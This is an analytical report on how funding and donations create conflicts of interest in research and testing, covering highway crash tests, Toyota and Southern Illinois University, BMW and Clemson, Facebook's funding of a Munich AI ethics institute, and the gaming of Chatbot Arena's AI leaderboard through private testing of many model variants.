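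Disclosure would probably have changed little in 2005. FHWA already knew who had invented the technology, since its administrator had given the developers an award in 1991, but it did not know about the narrower channel. Another change announced in May 2015 addresses that problem more directly. From January 2016, anyone seeking approval for a modification had to crash-test it under the newer MASH criteria, even if the original device had passed the old ones. If the developer reports a modification, the laboratory can no longer decide that it is too small to need a new test.

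The Texas A&M Transportation Institute (2010) also has a rule on financial conflicts of interest in research. It first approved the rule five years after the 2005 test and last revised it in March 2025.

GAO made five recommendations in 2016, and the Department of Transportation agreed with all of them. By 2018 FHWA had carried out two, making sure that states had written crash-test policies and reporting on the move to MASH. The two that deal with conflicts of interest were still open in April 2026, according to GAO. FHWA had drafted guidance on separating designers from testers and was reviewing it. It planned to seek an outside body to verify test results only after the state highway officials' association had finished revising MASH.

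The recommendation on research into how devices perform on real roads was also open. The agency's leaders were reviewing a final report on the subject, and officials had no plans for more such research, although some states were considering their own.

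## Southern Illinois University and Toyota

In 2010, a professor at Southern Illinois University Carbondale (SIU) publicly criticised the cars of Toyota, which gave the university money. At Texas A&M, by contrast, engineers tested and defended a product that earned their university money.

Toyota was then recalling millions of vehicles after drivers reported that their cars sped up on their own. The recalls eventually covered nearly eight million vehicles in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Toyota blamed floor mats that trapped the accelerator pedal and pedals that stuck, and insisted its electronics were sound. David Gilbert, who had taught automotive technology for almost 30 years and had just bought a Toyota pickup, decided in January 2010 to check the electronics himself.

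### What Gilbert did to the cars

In a car with an electronic throttle, no cable connects the accelerator pedal to the engine. Two sensors on the pedal each send the engine computer a voltage that rises as the driver presses down. The computer uses the second sensor to check the first. If the signals look wrong, the computer should store a fault code, switch on a warning light and limit the engine's power.

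Gilbert got around this check in two steps. He first joined the two signal wires through a resistor. The car could still be driven and no code was stored, but the computer no longer had two independent signals to compare. He then briefly connected the joined wires to the sensors' five-volt supply. The computer treated the higher voltage as a driver flooring the pedal and opened the throttle fully, again without storing a code.

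In *Toyota Sudden Unintended Acceleration*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee on 23 February, Gilbert (2010) reported the same result in all four Toyotas he had tested. He called the findings preliminary, warned that four vehicles could not represent every Toyota, and asked for tests of other makes.

He had first taken the discovery to Toyota and to NHTSA. When neither showed much interest, he contacted Safety Research & Strategies, the firm that later campaigned against the ET-Plus. It hired him at $150 an hour and supplied $4,000 worth of diagnostic tools, according to the firm's *You Don't Tug on Superman's Cape* (2010). Bensinger and Vartabedian (2010) reported that the firm's president, Sean Kane, acknowledged to Congress that five trial lawyers with cases against Toyota supported him financially.

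Gilbert therefore had his own conflict of interest. He told the university about the consultancy in writing, and his dean wished him luck. In his written testimony, he attributed the research to curiosity and did not mention the payment, but even Toyota acknowledged that the link with Kane came out at the hearing.

### Exponent's rebuttal

Toyota's defence lawyers commissioned a reply from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Its engineers repeated Gilbert's procedure on a 2010 Avalon and got the same result. In Exponent's *Evaluation of the Gilbert Demonstration* (2010) they argued that he had merely wired the pedal to "an engineered circuit". For the same thing to happen on the road, they said:

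- The insulation would have to fail on both signal wires and on a power wire.
- The signal wires would have to connect with a resistance of about 50 to 250 ohms, the range they measured on the Avalon.
- The connection to the power wire would have to come second.

Most other combinations would set a fault code. Gilbert's exact procedure set one on a 2007 Camry, and Exponent had to add another resistor to avoid the code. The engineers also argued that such damage would leave visible traces, and they had found none on the used computers, connectors and wiring they had inspected.

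These were good reasons to think the failure was rare. Exponent was also right to criticise ABC News, which had broadcast the demonstration the night before the hearing. The network later acknowledged that it had spliced in footage of a rev counter filmed in a parked car.

The complaint about rewiring was weaker, because testing whether a computer detects a fault requires creating one, and Gilbert never claimed to have found such a fault in a customer's car. Exponent also produced the same surge in a Mercedes, a BMW, a Honda, a Subaru and a Chrysler, using slightly different resistances. This result fits a weakness common to the industry as well as it fits Exponent's conclusion that the demonstration was artificial.

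The two sides mainly disagreed about how likely the two faults were to occur together. Two rare faults will almost never occur at the same moment, but a first fault that sets no diagnostic code can go unnoticed until a second one occurs. Neither side had measured how often the first fault occurred.

### The review by a Stanford professor

Toyota also asked Chris Gerdes, who directed an automotive research centre at Stanford, a private university, to review Gilbert's work. At a Toyota press conference on 8 March 2010, Gerdes said the work "could result in misguided policy and unwarranted fear". His main finding was that Gilbert's report contained no evidence of a real-world malfunction that Toyota's system could not detect. Toyota said it had not paid him for the review.

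Gerdes's centre did receive money from Toyota. Bensinger and Vartabedian reported that carmakers paid at least $50,000 each to become affiliates, and Toyota also supported other research at Stanford's engineering school, according to Truthdig's *What Do Toyota and Big Tobacco Have in Common?*. Gerdes had disclosed the centre's funding and said that he had reached his conclusions with "complete independence". His later comments to congressional investigators support that claim, because they did not help Toyota's case. According to the subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, Gerdes called Gilbert's approach a legitimate starting point for a deeper inquiry.

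Toyota pointed out that it also funded SIU's automotive programme. Gilbert's example shows that a professor can disagree with a donor, but it does not show how many others at donor-funded programmes chose not to look for a fault.

Exponent was much less independent than Gerdes. By May 2010 it had billed Toyota $3.3 million for 11,000 hours of work on unintended acceleration, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota's Credibility Gap Assumes Grand Canyon Proportions* (2010). That is $300 an hour, twice Gilbert's rate. Toyota's lawyers also had the right to approve publication of Exponent's work, Representative Henry Waxman said at a May 2010 hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Update on Toyota and NHTSA's Response* (2012).

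### The later evidence

NASA engineers tested Gilbert's theory for NHTSA and reported in February 2011. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* confirmed that two faults together could open the throttle without setting a diagnostic code, but only with precise resistances, an exact circuit configuration and the right timing.

The engineers also found the first half of Gilbert's scenario in a customer's car. They took apart its faulty accelerator pedal and found a tin whisker, a thin crystal that can grow from tin plating, connecting the two signals with a resistance of 248 ohms. Another whisker of similar length was growing from a five-volt terminal next to a signal terminal but had not touched anything. Pedals that had not failed had whiskers in similar places.

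When NASA recreated the 248-ohm connection in a 2005 Camry, the car sometimes responded jerkily and could reach full throttle without the safety feature that lets the brake override the accelerator. It did not run away, because releasing the pedal always closed the throttle and the brakes still worked. The customer's car had also stored a fault code, which was consistent with Exponent's argument. Warranty records contained no surge in such codes, and six cars that owners had complained about showed no sign of the necessary connections.

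NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) called the two-fault failure theoretically possible but found no evidence that it had happened on the road. The agency attributed the prolonged high-speed incidents mostly to floor mats. It thought the most likely cause of many low-speed incidents was drivers pressing the wrong pedal.

The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, announced that "the verdict is in" and that no electronic cause existed. NASA had been more careful, writing that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". That June a Toyota executive told shareholders it was "extremely regrettable" that Gilbert had not apologised (Schmitt, 2011, *Toyota Still Mad At David Gilbert, Wants Apology*).

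In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury ordered Toyota to pay $3 million over a 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry that killed one woman and injured another. Toyota said it strongly disagreed with the verdict and settled confidentially before the jury could decide on punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3M Verdict* (2013). Software expert Michael Barr had testified that several faults in the throttle software could have caused the crash. Toyota had won three earlier jury verdicts, but none of those cases involved Barr's software claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013).

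Barr says in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) that his team of seven engineers had worked on Toyota's source code since January 2012 and that his report ran to more than 800 pages. NASA had searched more than 280,000 lines of code and found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration on its own. The jury sided with the plaintiffs, but its verdict did not settle the engineering dispute, and Barr blamed software, whereas Gilbert had studied wiring faults.

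Gilbert was right that the computer could miss some faults, which Toyota had previously denied. Nobody has shown that the failure he produced caused a crash. His testimony claimed little more than the evidence supported, although the ABC broadcast went further.

### Toyota's gifts and the pressure on the university

Toyota had recruited students at SIU since the mid-1980s, and two of its managers sat on the automotive programme's advisory board. Toyota said it had given the university about $200,000 in grants, half of it for a transport education centre. It also gave vehicles and parts and, from 2007, scholarships worth $6,000 to $8,000 a year. These sums were small for a university of 20,000 students but mattered to one department. In 2022 industry still supplied most of the programme's fleet of about 130 vehicles, according to Southern Illinois University's *SIU Automotive continues its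 70-year history of setting the pace* (2022).

According to messages described in the Associated Press' *The Professor Who Battled Toyota And Survived*, published in July 2010, a lawyer for Toyota asked within days of the testimony to meet Gilbert and university officials about his use of donated Toyota vehicles and "related matters". At the meeting on 2 March, the visitors pressed Gilbert to justify his testimony, and he refused to go beyond what he had told Congress. The two Toyota managers resigned from the advisory board, and the company withdrew offers to fund two spring-break internships.

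On 8 March the chancellor, Sam Goldman, received an email from Mark Thompson, an SIU graduate who said he worked for Toyota's American sales company. Thompson reminded Goldman of the company's donations, including a $100,000 cheque in 2008, and asked why the university allowed such work. He wrote of Gilbert, "I believe he should not be an employee of our fine university."

Toyota denied that its support had changed because of the research. It said that the managers resigned to avoid any appearance of influence over Gilbert's testimony, that the weak economy led it to cut internships at many universities, and that Thompson wrote from a personal account and did not speak for the company. Each explanation is plausible. Managers who stayed on the board could also have been accused of interfering, though the Associated Press reported that they left after Gilbert testified. Toyota gave no figures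 for the internship cuts at other universities.

Whether or not Thompson spoke for the company, his message worried the university. Goldman replied that SIU was taking the matter very seriously, partly because of "our very strong desire to maintain our relationship with Toyota". He added that faculty were free to do independent research and publish it as long as they followed the rules on ethics and conflicts of interest.

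By then, according to Safety Research & Strategies, administrators had taken away Gilbert's keys to the test vehicles, barred him from further research and rewritten his contract to make him visit Exponent in California. Safety Research & Strategies had employed Gilbert, so it was not a neutral source. The Associated Press reported only that the university had asked him to visit Exponent and that he agreed "to keep the peace". Waxman wrote to thank Gilbert on 26 March and sent copies to the university's leaders. By mid-April Gilbert had his keys back, and a university lawyer had conceded that he had broken no policy.

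Gilbert kept his post and told the Associated Press that he had never felt his job was in danger. Southern Illinois University's *Automotive Technology Faculty* now lists him as an associate professor emeritus. His research partner, Omar Trinidad, had more to lose as an assistant professor without tenure. Before Gilbert testified, Trinidad asked the dean whether the findings could jeopardise his chances of tenure, and the dean reassured him.

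Toyota was entitled to dispute the research in public. The university could reasonably ask whether Gilbert, a paid consultant, had used donated cars properly, but it should have done so before restricting his work. Complaints to the university about his job were improper even if he was wrong, because Toyota could respond with a better experiment.

Toyota also polled the public on ways to discredit Gilbert and Kane. It defended testing such messages as common and legitimate, and said it had run no advertisements on the subject (UPI, 2010). Michael Burgess, a Republican on the subcommittee, joked that if polling were a crime, all its members would have to leave.

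### How a gift becomes leverage

Toyota's gifts gave it no contractual say over Gilbert's results, but it could stop donating at any time without explanation. A research contract can guarantee the right to publish, and donor-funded professorships often come with a written agreement, but an ordinary gift may give a university no terms to enforce. If Toyota stopped donating, the loss would fall mainly on people other than Gilbert, such as students who need internships and colleagues who teach with donated cars. Administrators who want the next gift may therefore restrain a researcher without the donor asking them to. This would be less likely if donors' complaints about research went to an official with no role in fundraising.

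### What the public-records law can reach

Goldman's reply became public because the Associated Press obtained the messages. In its article, the AP does not explain how, but Illinois law gave reporters a way to demand them. Under the state's Freedom of Information Act, a public university may have to release written communication to or from its employees about university business (University of Illinois, 2023). SIU had already lost a case under the act in 2007, when an appeals court ruled that it could not withhold its president's contract from a weekly newspaper (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *University President's Salary Public Record, Illinois Appeals Court Rules*, 2007). Such laws generally do not cover private universities, so an outsider could not have used one to read Stanford's correspondence with Toyota.

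The law is a limited safeguard because it works only after the pressure has occurred, and requesters have to know roughly what to ask for. Anyone can request emails without giving a reason, according to the University of Illinois' *Illinois Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, so a company can also use the law to read a critic's correspondence. The law did not cover Toyota's own files, and the polling documents came out only because Congress demanded them. Congress was limited too, because it could obtain only records that existed. Exponent had no written plan for its Toyota study, and a former engineer there told committee staff that the firm avoided creating documents that a lawsuit might expose.

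## Donated chairs and institutes at Clemson and Munich

Unlike Toyota's gifts to Southern Illinois University, a donated chair usually comes with an agreement that the donor and the university (or its fundraising foundation) sign before anyone takes the post. The terms of the agreement determine how well it protects the university.

To fund a permanent chair, a donor gives the university a capital sum to invest, and the returns cover the professor's salary and research costs. A university that spends 4% of a $10 million fund each year has $400,000 a year for the post indefinitely, and the donor has no further payments to withhold. Other donors pay annually for a fixed period, and the agreement may let them stop early.

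Rae Goldsmith of the Council for Advancement and Support of Education, an American association for university fundraisers, told Inside Higher Ed that donors typically choose the subject of a chair but not the person who holds it. The university chooses that person, normally through a committee of professors.

These terms matter more than the size of the gift. A company that has paid $10 million outright and had no part in the appointment has little influence over the professor, apart from the prospect of another gift. The university has more reason to keep a company happy if it pays $1 million a year and can stop at any time. If the company can also veto the appointment, that power may affect whom the university chooses even if the company never uses it.

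### BMW's gift to Clemson

In 2002 BMW gave $10 million to Clemson University, a public university in South Carolina 50 miles from BMW's only North American factory. It was the largest cash donation Clemson had ever received. The money endowed two chairs at a new graduate school of automotive engineering. The state matched the donation, so each chair had an endowment of about $10 million.

BMW helped shape the school as well as fund it. According to APLU, an association of public universities, BMW was the first to identify a need for the school's degrees. Browning (2006) reported in *BMW's Custom-Made University*, a New York Times article, that the company had largely created the curriculum, at Clemson's urging. BMW also drew up profiles of its ideal students, gave Clemson a list of professors and specialists to interview, and had the right to approve the buildings' appearance. A council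 of BMW managers met monthly to advise on the curriculum.

BMW's factory probably contributed more to this influence than its gift did. The company's $10 million was less than 5% of the roughly $215 million that had gone into the automotive campus by 2006, mostly from the state. The car industry employed 31,000 people in South Carolina, and BMW was spending another $400 million on its plant. In return, the state paid $15 million for a research centre beside the new school. The EDU Ledger's *Clemson University to Establish Automotive Research Center* reports that Clemson would own the building and BMW would lease space in it. Clemson could hardly treat BMW as an ordinary donor when the state was competing for the company's investment.

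The state also promoted the chairs to companies as a business investment. *Investor Spotlight*, a brochure from SmartState, South Carolina's program for matching such gifts, lists research savings and access to the work of leading researchers among the benefits. A donor who has read it might reasonably expect something in return.

### Research and publication at Clemson

Clemson's vice-president for research, Christian Przirembel, expected companies, mostly BMW, to pay for up to 30% of the new school's research, nearly double the share in Clemson's other fields. Clemson would own any inventions, and BMW would hold licences to patents from its own projects and pay royalties on them.

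BMW would also review students' papers to keep proprietary information out of publications. Companies often ask for this, and it is reasonable when a student has seen unreleased designs. But the company is usually the best judge of what is proprietary, and a fault that a student found in BMW's software might well count as proprietary. A time limit on the review and an appeal to someone outside the company would reduce the risk of BMW keeping such a fault out of print.

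The two chairs existed to develop cars with industry, not to grade them for the public. The conflict of interest would become serious if a regulator or a court asked one of the professors for an opinion on a BMW. It could also affect judgements about BMW's competitors. In September 2002 a law firm representing Clemson wrote that other carmakers could give money but that BMW would have "an exclusive status with regard to the Clemson campus". A rival carmaker would have reason to distrust a test of its cars there. Ohio State University, by contrast, was working with General Motors, Ford, DaimlerChrysler and Honda at the same time, so no single company had exclusive status.

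### The interviews with BMW

Clemson required every finalist for the BMW chairs to interview with the company. Przirembel saw nothing inappropriate in this, because BMW only gave its views to the search committee, which made the decision. "The company does not have the opportunity to say Yes or No," he told Inside Higher Ed. He added that Clemson had also let other donors of chairs interview finalists.

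Elizabeth Kunkel, who chaired Clemson's Faculty Senate, supported the automotive programme and considered industry-sponsored research normal, but was surprised to learn that a corporate donor could interview job candidates. Roger Bowen, general secretary of the American Association of University Professors, called the arrangement "very worrisome and inappropriate". He accepted that a donor could choose the academic discipline, but thought a faculty committee should decide whom to hire.

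The practical argument for the interviews is that a professor whose job is to work with carmakers needs to get on with their engineers, and BMW's engineers can tell whether a candidate understands the industry. Thomas Kurfess, whom Clemson hired from the Georgia Institute of Technology as the first BMW professor, said the interview had not bothered him. He thought real ties to industry would help win federal research money.

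Clemson's best evidence that it kept control is that it hired nobody from BMW's list. This shows that BMW could not dictate an appointment, but it is weak evidence against subtler effects. An engineer who had publicly criticised BMW's cars might not apply for a post that required an interview with the company. Search committee members might also hesitate to reject BMW's favourite if they hoped for more money. Goldsmith raised this second possibility, asking whether a donor's ability to make future gifts implied control over the choice. The prospect of more support was real at Clemson. More than 20 years after the gift, BMW was sponsoring a student project to build a car that produces more energy than it uses in a day's commuting, according to Clemson University's *Clemson partners with BMW of North America for Deep Orange 17*.

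Kunkel's remarks suggest an alternative to the private meeting that every finalist had to attend. She said that anyone could attend a candidate's public lecture and that she would not mind if BMW's staff did. The company could then comment on the candidates like any other member of the audience.

### The developer's lawsuit

Many of these details became public only because Clifford Rosen, a Florida property developer, sued Clemson. In May 2002 he had signed a contract with the university for a project built around a $50 million wind tunnel, which Clemson planned to rent to racing teams for at least $2,000 an hour. Rosen alleged that BMW wanted a supply of engineers and its own research centre instead, and that it threatened to take its money to Tennessee unless Clemson dropped him.

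Rosen's lawyer obtained handwritten notes from the files of the chief financial officer of Clemson's endowment. The notes, dated August 2002, describe an exchange between BMW and Clemson officials and include the line "BMW is going to drive the entire campus". The line is striking but weak evidence, because people say many things in negotiations that never reach a contract. The law firm's letter about exclusive status is stronger evidence because it came from Clemson's side. Rosen's account of the threat was an allegation by a man who had lost a large project, and no court had ruled on it when Browning wrote.

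Clemson officials filed affidavits saying that BMW had exerted no undue control and that the two sides had negotiated at arm's length. They also complained that press coverage exaggerated BMW's influence and ignored Clemson's duty, as a land-grant university, to support the state's economy. (Land-grant universities were founded with US federal help to teach practical subjects such as farming and engineering.) Robert Hitt, who managed public relations at the BMW plant, said that "BMW has not captured Clemson", but asked where else the company would find its future managers.

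BMW had a legitimate interest in how a nearby university trained engineers, and Clemson gained a doctoral programme that no other American university offered. Clemson could have accepted BMW's advice on the curriculum without promising the company exclusive status or requiring the interviews, though BMW might then have gone elsewhere.

### Facebook and the Technical University of Munich

In January 2019 Facebook announced $7.5 million over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), a German public university. Facebook (2019) described the institute as independent and said that Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics at TUM, would lead it. The institute would study safety, privacy, fairness and transparency, and advise developers on good practice. It would help define the standards by which other people judged Facebook's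 products, though it would not test the products itself.

Critics saw the gift as an attempt to repair Facebook's reputation after a series of data scandals. A German article listed under *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* called it successful marketing, although Lütge described it as a win for both sides. Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* reported the accusation of "ethics washing", in which a company funds ethics work to look responsible without changing how it behaves.

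Facebook's $7.5 million gift let the institute start quickly because it was spread over five years, at $1.5 million a year. Invested permanently and spent at 4% a year, it would have produced $300,000 annually. But the institute would soon need new money. Bloomberg's *Facebook Endows AI Ethics Institute at German University TUM* described the gift as an "initial grant" and reported that the institute would also look for other funders. According to Times Higher Education, the money paid for temporary posts rather than permanent chairs. This spared the university a long commitment to Facebook but left the researchers dependent on the next round of funding. Lütge was more secure because he had held an endowed chair at TUM since 2010.

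### What the contract reportedly said

TUM presented Facebook's gift as free of conditions, saying it came "without further specifications". AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019) described the donation in similar terms when the institute opened that October.

The contract was confidential, but the German press reported parts of it. Two clauses attracted criticism:

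- Lütge had to head the institute, unless Facebook approved someone else.
- Facebook could stop the funding at any time after its first payment.

The first payment was $1.5 million and Facebook could stop paying without giving reasons, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. That is a weak source, though the sum is a fifth of the $7.5 million total, which fits five equal payments. If it is right, the remaining $6 million depended on Facebook choosing to continue.

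A gift with these clauses is not unconditional in the ordinary sense. In the university's defence, neither clause specifies what a researcher must study or conclude. Donors often want to know who will spend their money, and Lütge was an established scholar in the field whom the university may well have proposed itself.

The right to stop the payments is the more serious of the two. If the institute had published a damaging study of Facebook in its second year, the company could have ended the payments without mentioning the study. Outsiders could not have told whether the study was the reason, just as they could not with Toyota in Illinois.

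The clause on the director limited the university's control over its own staff. In 2021 the Bavarian government dismissed Lütge from its ethics council after he publicly criticised Covid lockdowns. It said that his statements were incompatible with the post, and he rejected the council chair's complaint that he had seemed to speak for the council. The government could act alone, but if the university had wanted a new director for the institute at that point, it would have had to get Facebook's approval or risk losing the funding.

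A funder can also influence research by naming the director, even if it never interferes afterwards. Order ethics, Lütge's approach to business ethics, emphasises the rules within which companies compete and the advantages that everyone gains from those rules. He had published on it well before 2019, so Facebook's money did not create his views. But a company can support a scholar whose approach it likes and leave him entirely free, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues' idea of industrial selection applies to cases like this. Whether Facebook chose Lütge because of his approach is unknown.

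By the American fundraisers' standard, the Munich clause went further than Clemson's interviews, because Facebook could reportedly block a candidate while BMW could only comment on candidates. The comparison is slightly unfair to Munich, because Facebook had a say over an institute's directorship, not a professorship.

### Who checked the university's assurances

Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government in July 2019 whether it knew the contents of the contract and how it was worded. The science ministry replied that it did not have the text, but said Facebook could have no influence on the research, which is the condition universities must meet when they accept company money. The reply, printed in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019), relied on what the university had told the ministry.

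The ministry listed several safeguards. The institute was free to set its own research agenda and choose its partners, and an independent international advisory board would help protect that freedom. The gift also fell under two binding university codes, one on fundraising and one on research.

In February the federal government answered questions from the Left party, recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019). It said that universities decide for themselves whether to accept private money, subject to state law, and must make their own arrangements to protect academic freedom. It had no information about the agreement with Facebook and no systematic overview of company-funded AI research at German universities.

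An advisory board can defend the institute's choice of topics, and IEAI's *Statement of Integrity* commits the institute to all of the university's codes of conduct, but neither safeguard can make a company continue paying. Because the contract was confidential, people outside the university could not read it to judge whether it complied with the codes, though the ministry could have asked for a copy before vouching for the arrangement.

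Lütge told Times Higher Education that the institute was "entirely free" in its research. He said its researchers would share their views with Facebook, as they would with others. In its announcement, Facebook offered closer involvement, with an "industry perspective on academic research proposals" that would make them "more actionable and impactful". Researchers could ignore such advice, but comments on a proposal come before the work starts, when a funder can most easily steer a study towards a question it prefers. A researcher on a temporary contract may also find them harder to ignore than a professor would.

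The five years of funding should have ended around the beginning of 2024, but the institute was still operating in November 2026, when its website, including IEAI's *Psyche.AI*, listed centres for AI in finance and for AI in space and defence. Its survival suggests that it did not depend on Facebook alone, but is a poor measure of its independence. A better measure would compare what the institute published about Facebook with what it published about other technology companies, both during the five years and afterwards. An outsider could make this comparison, since the website also lists the institute's annual reports and academic publications.

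## Berkeley's Chatbot Arena and the companies it ranks

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now routinely cite its rankings when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Gifts funded the site while it was a university project, and some came from companies it ranked. The site has since become a private company, first called LMArena and now Arena, and AI companies pay it to evaluate their models.

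### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any question, and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor votes for one answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explained in *Chatbot Arena* that fixed sets of test questions lose their value because models may have been trained on them, whereas visitors keep supplying new ones.

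A plain win rate would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. The team therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. It gives each AI model a rating and finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. On the scale the site uses, which comes from chess, the predicted result of a contest is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

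Two models with equal ratings each win half their contests against each other. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64%, and one with a ten-point lead wins 51.4%.

The site pairs models only partly at random. Its 2024 design favoured pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. To keep this from distorting the ratings, the calculation gave less weight to each vote on a frequently chosen pair.

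To check the visitors' judgement, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students fact-check and re-judge samples of the contests. The students agreed with the visitors 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Visitors sometimes missed factual errors. Chiang and colleagues also warned that the visitors were mostly hobbyists and researchers, and that their votes measured helpfulness but not safety.

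### From student project to company

Chatbot Arena began as a side project of LMSYS, a Berkeley research group. In the launch announcement, still available as LMArena's *Chatbot Arena*, the team thanked MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, for donated computing. The team also had its own conflict of interest, because its members had built Vicuna, one of the chatbots on the site. Blind voting was a good safeguard, since visitors could not tell which answers were Vicuna's.

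In 2024, Chiang and colleagues named Kaggle (which Google owns), the venture capital firm a16z, Hugging Face, Together AI and Anyscale as sponsors, and acknowledged partial support from Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and others. The paper also lists Google and Hugging Face among the developers whose latest models the team was testing. In its published policy, LMSYS (2024) answered a question about conflicts of interest by stating that the project was "only funded by gifts", in money, cloud credits or API credits, with "no strings attached". API credits let the site use a company's model without paying for it.

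The founders incorporated Chatbot Arena in April 2025. They were Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, both postdoctoral researchers at Berkeley, and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had co-founded the data company Databricks. Investors have since put in $450 million.

| Date | Lead investors | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | a16z and UC Investments | $100 million | About $0.6 billion |
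| January 2026 | Felicis and UC Investments | $150 million | $1.7 billion |
| October 2026 | Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures | $200 million | $3.1 billion |

LMArena announced the first round itself. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reported the January valuation and put it at three times the earlier one. The latest figures are from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

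UC Investments manages the assets of the University of California, so the university invested in a company that began in one of its own laboratories. This is an institutional conflict of interest, like the University of Michigan's shares in vehicle start-ups. The announcements do not give the size of the university's stake. The list of investors in the October round does not include UC Investments, but the list is partial, so the absence does not show that the university has sold its stake.

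Fees quickly became the main source of income. On 16 September 2025 the company launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI labs and other businesses detailed analyses of how visitors judge their models. According to The Next Web, the service's annualised revenue had reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026, both extrapolated from shorter periods. Angelopoulos, the chief executive, has said that customers pay for what they use, so income could fall if labs test less. The October announcement put annualised revenue above $100 million but did not break this down between the labs that Arena ranks and other customers.

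Arena used to get free access to models, but according to Sacra, an investment research firm, it now pays many providers for access. An AI company can therefore be Arena's supplier, its customer and a competitor on its leaderboard.

### What the critics found

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's practices favoured a few large companies. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS later accepted the paper. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models the site ranked, and the others came from universities and a non-profit institute.

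They disclosed this and explained how the work began. In 2024 Cohere noticed that its model Aya Expanse was appearing in fewer contests than competitors' models. It asked the organisers about this and learned that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model at once. Cohere therefore had a grievance as well as a commercial interest. But an outsider would have struggled to do the same audit, because it used 43,000 contests that the site had shared with Cohere and 197,000 conversations sent to Cohere's own models.

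In all, Singh and colleagues examined two million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers, mostly from records the site had published. To find the private tests, they also collected 5,800 live contests between January and March 2025 and recorded anonymous models' answers about their identity. Wrong answers about a model's maker could have misled them, but they probably also missed some tests, because they did not count those on most of the site's specialist leaderboards.

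"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before the company released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Adding the leaderboard for image understanding raised Meta's total to 43. Academic laboratories had none. The test's rules allowed selective publication, because a developer received its private scores, did not have to publish any of them, and could release the variant that had done best.

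The site also showed some companies' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. The rating formula corrects for how often the site shows each pair, so this should not by itself raise a rating, but it does give companies more data. A developer that runs its own model for the site sees every question that visitors put to it, whereas one whose model runs elsewhere could request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the test data and Google 19.2%. The companies that had donated access thus got valuable data in return, even if the gifts came without conditions.

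To measure how much such data help, the team trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training material came from the site. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions published by the site's organisers, with an OpenAI model as the judge. The copy trained without site data won 23.5% of comparisons with a rival model, while the copy trained with 70% site data won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the site data had made the model better at answering in ways this audience preferred without making it more knowledgeable.

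Repeated questions also help a company that has seen earlier data. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

The paper's complaint about retired models is weaker. The site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues stressed that 64% of the silently retired models were open, meaning anyone can download them. But the site had retired open models at only a modestly higher rate, 88% or 89%, compared with 80% for proprietary ones. The objection to the lack of notice was better founded.

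### What choosing the best of 27 is worth

If a company tests 27 equally good variants, their measured ratings will still differ because each is based on a limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest of the 27 ratings will be on average 2.0σ above their true rating. The figure is 1.5σ for ten variants and 2.2σ for 50.

The size of σ depends on the number of votes, n. For a model that wins about half its contests against opponents with well-established ratings, it is roughly:

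σ ≈ (400 / ln 10) × (2 / √n) ≈ 347 / √n rating points

| Votes for each variant | σ | Expected bonus for publishing the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 2,000 | 8 points | 16 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

Singh and colleagues ran a live experiment that provides a check on these numbers. In March 2025 they entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling the organisers. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. The margins of error averaged about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, σ was about 11, as the formula predicts for 1,000 votes. A company that could publish the best of 27 such scores would expect to gain about 22 points. Against an equal opponent, that would raise its predicted win rate from 50% to only 53%, which few users would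 notice. But its model would move up several places on the leaderboard, since four models had fit within a 17-point gap.

Votes cast after release gradually remove the bonus. If the published rating combines 2,000 private votes with 2,000 new ones, the expected bonus falls from 16 points to eight. The rating is most inflated when the model first appears on the leaderboard, which is also when the company is most likely to advertise it.

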